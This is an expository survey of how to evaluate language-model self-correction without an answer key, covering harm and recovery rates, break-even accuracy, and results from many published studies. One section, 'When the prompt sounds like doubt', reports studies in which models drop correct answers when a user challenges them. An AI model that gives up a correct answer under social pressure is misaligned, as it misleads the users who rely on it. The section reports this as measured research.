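# Evaluating self-correction in language models without an answer key

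## What self-correction is and what an evaluation of it must measure

In self-correction, a large language model revises its own earlier answer, once or over several rounds. In the most common form, the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and then tries to improve the answer using that review, with a separate prompt for each step. Some versions skip the written review. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme as two functions. A critic takes the question and the answer and returns feedback, which may be a score, a yes-or-no verdict or a passage of text. A refiner takes the question, the answer and the feedback and returns a new answer. The same model can fill both roles without further training, which makes the method easy to try.

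*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes two transcripts of self-correction by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of her guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 friends, and the bags cost $2 each. The model first subtracts the four absentees, then multiplies the remaining twelve by 0.75, which counts the absentees twice and gives nine bags for $18. When prompted to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," the model says it made a mistake, multiplies 16 by 0.75 and reaches the right answer, $24. In the other problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5, and the model must work out what he spends in 30 days. It first answers correctly, with $2.50 a day and $75 in all. Given the same review prompt, it again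 says it made a mistake, but it now multiplies the daily cost by the 15 packs Terry needs instead of by the 30 days, and ends at $37.50. The two transcripts read much alike, and someone who had not done the sums would have little reason to trust one revision more than the other.

### Revision with and without outside evidence

In both transcripts the model received no new information. This is intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no tools, retrieved documents, test results or hint about whether the first answer was right. The alternative is revision guided by a verifier, meaning anything outside the model that checks an answer, such as a unit test, a proof checker or a trained scoring model. A programming assistant that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again is correcting itself with a verifier's help, because the error message gives it information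 it lacked on the first attempt.

An evaluator has to separate intrinsic revision from revision with a verifier, because a gain under a verifier may come entirely from the verifier. If the verifier is a good set of tests, each run records which programs passed before and after the revision, and those records can be used in place of labels. Intrinsic revision produces no such record. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confidence v.s. Critique* that the model must first decide for itself whether its answer is right, and only then keep or change it.

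The two kinds differ in where the evidence comes from, which does not determine how hard the checking is. Some tasks let a model check its own work almost mechanically. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can be very hard, but a candidate solution can be checked by substituting it into the formula. Revision on SAT problems can therefore be fully intrinsic and still rest on a sound check.

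An answer key, or ground truth, is a set of reliable labels saying which answers are right. Benchmarks come with one. Much of the work that people give to language models does not:

- With a new research question, nobody yet knows the answer.
- Advice about a career or an illness depends on the person, and its results arrive late or never.
- A long report contains hundreds of claims, and an expert would need days to check them.
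- In deployed traffic, the stream of requests to a live product, nobody marks the replies. A system may revise an answer automatically and show the user only the second version.

### The dispute over early results

The method drew wide attention with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which tested it on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. One model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it, up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains were very uneven. With GPT-4, the share of dialogue replies that judges preferred rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced the poor result in mathematics to the critique step, in which ChatGPT reported no errors for 94% of the problems. When they used an answer key to restrict refinement to wrong answers,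 GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points in mathematics, where it had gained nothing without the key.

The large gains came in tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. Four of the seven tasks had no automatic measure, so the researchers relied on preferences and similar judgments from people and GPT-4. The first reports of success therefore mixed scores against an answer key with opinions about which text was better.

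Huang and colleagues tested whether self-correction still improved reasoning without the answer key. They mainly examined RCI and Reflexion, two other methods from 2023, whose published results used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model tried again only when its answer was wrong. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key but fell to 38.1% after one round without it.

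The stopping rule alone could account for most of that rise. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who is told that one option is wrong and then gets up to two random guesses among the other four will find the right answer half the time. GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Random guessing on those questions under the same rule would have added 12.1 points, bringing accuracy to about 87.9%, less than two points below the reported figure.

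The stopping objection does not apply to the main results of Self-Refine, whose loop ran without the answer key. Huang and colleagues found a different fault in that work, a weak first prompt. One task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, although the feedback prompt included a request to identify missing words. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising these first answers with the loop lowered coverage to 75.1%.

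By 2024, researchers had confidently claimed both that language models can correct their own mistakes and that they can't. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) resolves most of this conflict by classifying studies by where the feedback came from and whether the first answers were the best the system could have given with the same information. A method that searches the web only when revising fails the second test, because it could have searched before answering. The survey found no convincing case of a prompted model correcting itself with its own feedback on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check the names one at a time. Revision also worked with reliable outside feedback, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of correction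 data, often more than 100,000 examples.

Kamoi and colleagues identify feedback as the bottleneck, since models usually correct an answer well when they have reliable feedback on what is wrong. The failures of Self-Refine are consistent with this. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 unsuccessful cases in mathematics and code, and attributed 33% to feedback that mislocated the error, 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, and 6% to poor revisions that followed good feedback.

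The negative finding of 2023 has not held for later models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that, with results pooled across models, intrinsic revision raised scores on every benchmark, with the largest and most consistent gains on SAT. The effect varied by model and task, and revision lowered the score for some combinations, so someone deploying a model cannot tell from either paper whether self-correction will help on their task.

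### Four transitions and a break-even point

On a task with an answer key, every item falls into one of four groups after a round of revision. A right answer stays right or becomes wrong, and a wrong answer becomes right or stays wrong. Three quantities determine the share of items in each group. Initial accuracy, a, is the share of first answers that are right. The harm rate, h, is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong. The recovery rate, r, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. Yang and colleagues call 1 − h the "confidence level" and r the "critique score".

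After revision, the right answers are those that stayed right, a(1 − h), together with those that revision repaired, (1 − a)r. Subtracting the initial accuracy a leaves the net change:

Δ = (1 − a)r − ah

The first term is the share of all items that revision corrected, and the second is the share that it made wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) stresses that this is an accounting identity and assumes no theory of how models behave. It holds exactly for any set of items whose outcomes were recorded both before and after revision.

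Setting Δ to zero gives r − a(r + h) = 0, and so the break-even accuracy is

a = r/(r + h)

Revision helps when initial accuracy is below that value and hurts when it is above. With r and h fixed, Δ falls linearly as a rises, from r when every first answer is wrong to −h when every first answer is right.

Take a revision procedure that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils only 5% of right ones, so that r = 0.30 and h = 0.05. Applied to 1,000 questions, it does the following:

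| First answer → revised answer | Share of all items | Items at a = 0.80 | Items at a = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | a(1 − h) | 760 | 855 |
| Right → wrong | ah | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong → right | (1 − a)r | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong → wrong | (1 − a)(1 − r) | 140 | 70 |
| Net change, Δ | (1 − a)r − ah | +2.0 points | −1.5 points |

The break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857. If a model starts at 90% accuracy, a procedure that is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one still lowers accuracy, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

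For revision to raise accuracy, the repair rate r must exceed the harm rate h multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the accuracy before revision. This multiplier grows quickly at high accuracy, and Reitich notes that it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, means that revision lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. A revision step that helped last year's model can therefore hurt a more accurate one.

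That inference needs care because r and h usually change when the model or the questions do. The errors that remain at 95% accuracy are probably harder to correct, so r may be lower for them. Reitich treats the two rates as properties of a whole setting (the model, the instruction, the information supplied and the mix of questions) and tested the effect of changing the mix. In that experiment, one model solved arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution. When the mix of easy and hard problems changed, predictions from a single pooled pair of rates missed the actual accuracy by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level of difficulty reduced the error to 3.8 points.

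The net change also gives a spoiled answer and a repaired one equal weight, but a user may not. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) adds a weight λ for the harm of a spoiled answer relative to the benefit of a repaired one. If the procedure revises every answer, and ignoring the extra computation, the break-even accuracy becomes r/(r + λh). In the example above, someone who minds a spoiled answer twice as much as a missed repair should stop revising once initial accuracy reaches 75%, instead of 85.7%.

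### What is missing without a key

The totals before and after revision may not be enough to determine the two rates. Reitich re-examined the GPT-4 result on GSM8K, where one round of intrinsic revision lowered the score from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Revision spoiled eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers had been wrong to begin with, so it repaired between zero and nine of them and spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones. The recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. In the run that used the answer key, the score rose from 191 to 195. The stopping rule protected every right answer, so h was zero by construction and the gain consists of exactly four repairs. That run therefore can't show how often a model spoils right answers when it has no key, which an evaluation of self-correction needs to measure.

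Without an answer key, the totals are also unavailable. Each of a, r and h is a share of answers that are right or wrong, so estimating any of them directly requires labels. An evaluator without labels can see the first answer, the critique, the revised answer and whether the two answers differ. With more computation, the evaluator can add the model's own signals, such as the probability it assigns to an answer, the confidence it states, or how often it gives the same answer when sampled again. These are proxy signals, observable quantities that stand in for correctness or improvement.

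None of these proxies determines the sign of Δ by itself. At a = 0.80, the procedure in the table changes 100 of 1,000 answers, correcting 60 and spoiling 40, so accuracy rises by 2 points. A worse procedure with r = 0.10 and h = 0.10 would also change 100 answers, but it would correct 20 and spoil 80, so accuracy would fall by 6 points. Both counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would make the number of changes even less informative. Researchers use benchmarks with answer keys to test whether a proxy can distinguish two such procedures. Whether the result carries over to the unlabelled work depends on how closely the benchmarks resemble it.

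## What studies with answer keys have found

In the broadest comparison of accuracy before and after revision, Zhang had 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) revise their answers on three benchmarks. BoolQ has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, the GSM8K test set has 1,319 word problems, and Corr2Cause has 2,246 items on whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. A few combinations are missing, leaving 82 pairings of a model with a benchmark. When every revision replaced the first answer, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 pairings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Across all 82 pairings, accuracy fell in 39, rose in 38 and stayed the same in five.

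Accuracy changed by less than one point in 45 of the 82 pairings. The large changes went in both directions. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. That is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the cause was probably a systematic fault, such as unreadable or reversed answers.

Zhang gives full transition counts for six pairings. The break-even accuracies below follow from those counts.

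| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 64.6% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
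| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 88.6% | +7.3 |

On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right answers to wrong ones. It fixed a larger share of its errors than Olmo did, but it lost accuracy because its starting accuracy was above its break-even point. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest harm rate of the six and also the largest gain. On GSM8K, it changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones, but it started with 1,089 wrong ones and corrected 381 of them.

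That gain calls for caution because 17.4% is a very low score for GSM8K. Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the older Llama-3-8B and 91.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 21.7% in Zhang's runs. The first answers in many of Zhang's runs probably had too little room for working; at least one run capped them at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. In that case, a second pass gives the model more room to calculate, and the gain is weak evidence that self-correction helps a model that has already worked the problem through.

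The Corr2Cause gains have a different weakness. Three models scored exactly 84.77% before revision, and three did afterwards. Such exact matches are very unlikely unless the models gave the same answer, presumably "no", to every question. If they did, a revision prompt could raise a model's score merely by pushing it towards "no", which may explain part of Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%.

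### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

Yang and colleagues treat keeping right answers (confidence) and fixing wrong ones (critique) as separate abilities. They measured both in eleven models, mostly from 2024, by asking each question again after the first answer. For GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge), this gives 33 pairs of harm and recovery rates. The harm rates range from 0.1% to 24.3%, with a median of 5.1%, and the recovery rates from 1.2% to 58.8%, with a median of 16.2%. A procedure with both median rates would leave accuracy unchanged if initial accuracy were about 76%.

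Models that fix more of their wrong answers often spoil more of their right ones. DeepSeek-7B-Chat rarely changed its answers, and on MMLU it spoiled 1.3% of its right answers and fixed 1.3% of its wrong ones. GLM4-9B-Chat changed its answers often, and on BoolQ it spoiled 22.9% of its right answers and fixed 45.5% of its wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 49.6% of its wrong answers on MMLU, the highest share of any model, but its accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3% because it also spoiled 11.6% of its right answers, which were far more numerous. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which Yang and colleagues think may come from shared training data.

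Prompts move a model along this trade-off. Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B one prompt that encouraged confidence in its answer and another that told it to look for errors. The figures are averages over the same three benchmarks:

| Revision prompt | Harm rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 9.1% | 29.3% |
| Encourage confidence | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| Look for errors | 32.2% | 48.7% |

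The error-hunting prompt repaired many more answers, but its harm rate more than tripled. Showing the model examples of successful corrections, or of right answers left unchanged, produced the same kind of trade-off. Only fine-tuning on both kinds of examples made the model better at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. Changing the wording of a revision prompt is therefore likely to change both the repair rate and the harm rate, usually in the same direction.

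On BoolQ, eight of the eleven models in Yang and colleagues' study gained accuracy, while 20 of the 28 in Zhang's lost it. Differences in initial accuracy explain much of this. Initial accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 80.5% in Yang and colleagues' study and from 77.8% to 91.4% in Zhang's, and it was higher in Zhang's even for models that appear in both. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, began at 58.8% and gained 2.1 points in Yang and colleagues' study, but began at 80.8% and lost 8.5 points in Zhang's. Applying the harm and recovery rates from Yang and colleagues' study (6.1% and 13.8%) to an initial accuracy of 80.8% predicts a loss of about 2.3 points. Initial accuracy can thus account for the change from a gain to a loss, but the rest of the loss must come from differences in the prompts or the procedure.

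### How low the harm rate has to be

Among stronger models, the harm rate seems to determine whether revision raises or lowers accuracy. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (first released in April 2026 as *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*), Liu and Meng tested repeated revision with seven models on GSM8K, the harder mathematics benchmark MATH, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several steps of reasoning. Only models that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones per round avoided a loss in accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini showed no change. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy.

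Liu and Meng then changed the harm rate directly. With an ordinary revision prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and lost 6.2 points. With a prompt that made it verify its answer first, its harm rate fell to zero and it gained 0.2 points. The same prompt made almost no difference to models already below the 0.5% boundary. Changing the prompt within a single model gives better evidence than comparing models, which differ in many ways at once. The gain was tiny, however. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt can prevent harm but that real improvement needs a higher recovery rate, which probably has to come from training.

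A 2% harm rate can remove at most two points in one round, so the 6.2-point loss must have built up over several. Zhang's harm rates describe a single revision, so they are not directly comparable. The 0.5% figure cannot serve as a general threshold, partly because the number of rounds and the initial accuracy vary. Five of the six pairings in the first table gained accuracy with harm rates between 1.4% and 19.1%, and all five started with accuracy well below their break-even points. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports a similar case, in which four models gave 680 mathematics answers and about 42% were right at first. Revision by the Self-Refine method spoiled 4.5% of the right answers and repaired 17.3% of the 393 wrong ones, for a gain of 8.1 points. At 95% initial accuracy, the same two rates would produce a loss of about 3.4 points.

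There is little direct evidence on whether the errors that strong models still make are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2025) tested a DeepSeek model that solved 94% of 500 difficult word problems. The model corrected five of its 30 errors without hints, and only eight when Li told it which step was wrong. With so few errors, the true recovery rate without hints could be from about 6% to 35%. Li had the model revise only its wrong answers, so the experiment gives no harm rate.

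### What the task changes

The effect of self-correction depended on the task for five models in Zhang's study, all trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. All five gained accuracy on GSM8K and lost accuracy on BoolQ. One of them, based on Qwen-32B, started with nearly the same accuracy on both, 87.2% on GSM8K and 88.9% on BoolQ, but gained 3.1 points on GSM8K and lost 0.8 on BoolQ. A model can recalculate the steps in an arithmetic solution, but a yes-or-no answer about a passage gives it less to check, and any change to a correct answer makes it wrong.

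Stav and colleagues chose their tasks with this difference in mind. Besides SAT, where a model can check a solution by substitution, they used BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. They report each transition as a share of all items. Dividing by the number of initially right or wrong answers gives the following harm and recovery rates, with harm first:

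| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% / 50% | 24% / 15% | 35% / 12% | 63% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 74% | 24% / 14% | 38% / 20% | 77% / 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% / 68% | 7% / 22% | 8% / 11% | 63% / 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% / 58% | 25% / 24% | 23% / 27% | 52% / 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% / 100% | 0.5% / 9% | 3% / 25% | 27% / 16% |

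The last row uses Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and BBEH and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE. The 100% recovery on SAT is less impressive than it looks, because only 3% of the first answers were wrong.

On SAT, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On HLE, Haiku changed more than three-quarters of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy still rose by 2.5 points because only 11% of its first answers had been right. Its second answer was right 23% of the time after a right first answer and 12% of the time after a wrong one. Much of this looks like guessing twice. A model that guesses again on hard multiple-choice questions will abandon most of its lucky first guesses, and its accuracy may rise or fall even if it has found no errors. Haiku's gain on HLE was not statistically significant, but DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini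 3.1 Flash Lite made significant gains of 6.5 and 7 points on the same questions.

Stav and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each BBEH sub-task on how easily an answer can be checked and how much reasoning the sub-task takes. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for checkability and 0.54 for reasoning. Revision raised scores only slightly or lowered them on sub-tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film. The ratings are model judgements, but they need no answer key, so an evaluator could make similar ones before running any experiments.

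Stav and colleagues also tested models on word games. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Three of the other four models improved only slightly, and none of them showed this pattern.

The effect of self-correction also depends on the answer format. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in multiple-choice and free-answer form. One dataset covered ambiguous pronouns and the other common misconceptions, and the models revised their answers up to five times. They left most of their multiple-choice answers unchanged, whether right or wrong, but changed many more of their free answers. Early changes to the free answers often corrected mistakes, while later rounds made a growing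 number of right answers wrong.

The multiple-choice columns for BBEH and HLE do not show this stability, so the multiple-choice format alone does not protect right answers from revision. Stav and colleagues made each model write a critique before revising on those benchmarks, whereas Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review earlier attempts. The critique step is a likely cause of the difference, because an error-hunting prompt strongly raised the harm rate for Llama-3-8B, but the questions and most of the models also differed.

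*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark CorrectBench, reports a gain in overall accuracy across commonsense reasoning, mathematics and code for models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. It compares the original scores with averages over several correction methods, calculated separately for intrinsic methods and those using outside help. An average can show a gain even when one method lowers accuracy on one of the tasks, so it is a weak guide to how any single method performs.

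A model that revises code without seeing test results can break a working program. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short Python programs that had already passed their tests, and 28 of them (7.8%) then failed. A model seems more likely to fix a failing program if it can sometimes solve the task. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studied repeated repair by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a failing program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one other first attempt at the same task had passed. The models in that study revised in response to feedback, so its recovery rates do not carry over to intrinsic revision. The pattern may still hold there, since a model that sometimes solves a task could do so on its second attempt.

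### When the prompt sounds like doubt

A model may also abandon an answer because the revision prompt sounds like an objection. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this with their FlipFlop experiment. They ran 67,640 short conversations with ten models on seven classification tasks, challenging each first answer with one of five follow-ups. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 points of accuracy. Some follow-ups applied real pressure, such as a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong. The bare question "Are you sure?" made the models change 24.8% of their right answers and lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. Adding "I don't think so" before the question raised those figures to 54.4% and 22.9 points.

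A user's doubt is a hint that the answer is wrong, so these are not clean measurements of intrinsic self-correction. But a model that has learned from human conversation may, to some extent, take a neutral request to double-check as the same hint, and FlipFlop gives a rough idea of how much that could lower accuracy.

Newer models still abandon right answers when challenged. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, under pushback, a small Qwen model and a small Llama model abandoned about 42% of their right answers and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, with written counterarguments. The most stable, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3%.

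The most recent models appear in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* by Huang and Zhang (2026), who are not the Huang and the Zhang of the earlier studies. They tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and paired every challenge with a control that removed only the user's challenging line. Six of the models also did arithmetic problems with known answers. On these problems, mild doubt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 drop its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 65 percentage points, because it recalculated more often when challenged. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under most of the politely worded challenges. When it recalculated, it ended with the right answer at least 84% of the time.

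Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. When a fairly confident user disagreed, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it had shown no working, it gave in 98% of the time. Both models ran with visible reasoning switched off, so the challenge may simply have prompted Sonnet to do calculations it could have done at the start. A second pass probably had much the same effect in Zhang's GSM8K runs.

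### How far the evidence reaches current models

Most of these results come from small models or from models at least a year old. Zhang left out commercial frontier models, and most of the models in Yang and colleagues' study date from 2024. Huang and Zhang's experiment includes frontier models from late 2026, but it measures how models respond when a user challenges them. The strongest models these studies tested on intrinsic revision include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Revision lowered GPT-5's accuracy and slightly raised that of the other two.

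Gemini 3 Pro Preview provides the most useful starting figures because its harm and recovery rates are both known on two parts of BBEH. It began at 80.9% on the open-answer questions and 84.0% on the multiple-choice ones, and revision raised both scores by a little over one point. If a similar model started at 90% on an unlabelled task, revision would raise its score by about 0.5 points at the open-answer rates, but lower it by about 0.6 at the multiple-choice rates. An evaluator working with a strong current model can therefore expect a small change, but cannot tell from published results whether the score will rise or fall.

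## Setting up the comparison so that a changed answer means something

When revision changes a strong model's score by only a point or so, measurement errors can easily be larger than the effect. The final answer may change after revision because the software extracted the wrong answer from one of the replies, because one reply was cut off at the length limit, or because the model would have answered differently if asked the same question again. An evaluator can check for most of these causes without labels.

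### Whether the software could read both answers

Models usually answer in free text, and a program called an extractor looks for the final answer, for example after an agreed marker. If it finds nothing, most benchmarks score the answer as wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem but reaches its token limit before writing the marker, and then gives the same answer after the marker in a shorter second reply. The benchmark will record a wrong answer becoming right, although the model never changed its answer.

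Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate such cases from real changes by splitting the net change Δ into three parts that add up to it exactly:

- **Content change** covers items with a readable answer both times. It is the share of all items that went from wrong to right, minus the share that went from right to wrong.
- **Newly readable answers** add the share of items whose first answer was unreadable and whose revised answer was right.
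- **Newly unreadable answers** subtract the share of items whose first answer was right and whose revised answer was unreadable.

Items with no readable answer either time count as wrong both times and contribute nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested 29 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. A selection of these results shows that the same kind of gain or loss can arise in different ways. ARC is a set of school science questions, and TriviaQA asks for short factual answers. All figures are percentage points, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

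| Model and benchmark | Net change | Content | Newly readable | Newly unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The largest gain, on MMLU, comes almost entirely from answers that the extractor could not read the first time. The 2B model gains 8 points overall but loses points on the answers that were readable throughout. The exception is TriviaQA, where a small gain comes from changed answers.

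Unreadable answers can produce a false loss just as easily. In an earlier set of runs, the revision prompt invited a full new solution, which often used up the token limit. Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.8 points on GSM8K under that prompt but gained 1.0 point with a shorter instruction and a higher token limit. The content change was −0.3 points both times. The researchers repeated eight combinations in this way, and the content change was not always so stable. For the 0.8B model on ARC, it went from +4.4 to −4.7 points.

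Part of that swing may come from misread answers. The extractor in the earlier runs sometimes accepted any standalone letter in unfinished reasoning. When Chen and colleagues prompted the models to state their answers on ARC, the stated letter matched the extracted one only 28% to 43% of the time. An evaluator should therefore check the extractor's output against a sample of replies read by hand. Answer markers can also cause problems. A published revision protocol called IoE asks for the answer between double hash signs, which Qwen3.5 also uses for headings, and the researchers traced small losses under that protocol to this overlap.

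A newly readable answer could still hide a real change of mind. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the text of both replies, added a short request for the final answer, and allowed the model to output only valid option letters or, for GSM8K, digits. Every reply then had a readable answer. If readability alone explained the difference between the net change and the content change, that difference should have vanished. It shrank by a median of 71% in the runs where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable. (Chen and colleagues give the number of such runs as eight, but only six in their table meet that cut-off.)

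In the largest case, the 9B model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, still well above the content change of under one point. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap without choosing between them. The content figure may leave out real corrections among the unreadable answers, or the forced request may itself give the model another chance. The first is plausible because replies that run out of room probably belong to harder questions, where there is more to correct on a second look.

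They also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Scores rose by 8.0 to 27.5 points in five runs, and the content change was exactly zero in each. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable, and four of the five runs exceeded the 25% limit the researchers had set for their main results. The token limit or answer format clearly did not suit these models, so the runs are weak evidence of how well the models revise.

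An evaluator without an answer key can still count how many answers were readable before and after self-correction, and how many readable answers changed. These counts put limits on the net change in accuracy. Suppose that among 1,000 items, 30 answers were readable both times but changed, 120 became readable and 10 became unreadable. The 30 changed answers can shift accuracy by at most 3 points in either direction. The newly readable answers add at most 12 points and the newly unreadable ones subtract at most 1, so the net change is between −4 and +15 points. If labels later show a gain of 10 points, at least 7 of them came from changes in readability.

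Counting changed answers is sometimes enough to determine the content change without an answer key. Gemma-4-12B, for example, gained 4 points on MMLU without changing any readable answer, so its content change had to be zero. The change rate D is most useful when it covers only items with two readable answers and treats equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. Chen and colleagues restrict their condition for a useful confidence gate to the same items because newly readable answers would inflate the recovery rate.

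### How many answers change when nothing is revised

Even a perfect extractor will find different answers if the model's output varies between runs. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained Qwen3-8B twice on the same 200 competition mathematics problems. They used temperature zero, at which the model always picks the most probable next token and so should repeat itself. Nine right answers became wrong and six wrong ones became right. If there had been a revision step between the two runs, an evaluator would have reported a loss of 1.5 points and concluded that revision spoils more answers than it fixes.

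Xu and colleagues studied which problems a model starts or stops solving when it learns from its own output, using the untrained model as a control. The same control applies to revision, because both kinds of study count items whose result differs between two runs. Unstable runs add to that count whether or not anyone has trained the model or asked it to revise.

Most of the instability came from servers processing many requests together. The size of the batch slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that choice. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts (8%) changed between runs. When Xu and colleagues sent requests one at a time, only four did (2%). The number of extracted answers that differed, which an evaluator could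 have counted without an answer key, fell from 25 to 5.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this numerical variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is uncertain. A revision prompt is also likely to change answers the model is uncertain about, so numerical variation and the prompt tend to affect the same items.

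Commercial models served over the internet have the same problem, and the evaluator can't control the batches. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced different text about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, although different wording need not mean a different answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that models acting as judges also vary at temperature zero, with GPT-4o-mini reversing 2.8% of its verdicts and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. An evaluator who uses a model to compare first and revised answers needs to repeat the judging as well.

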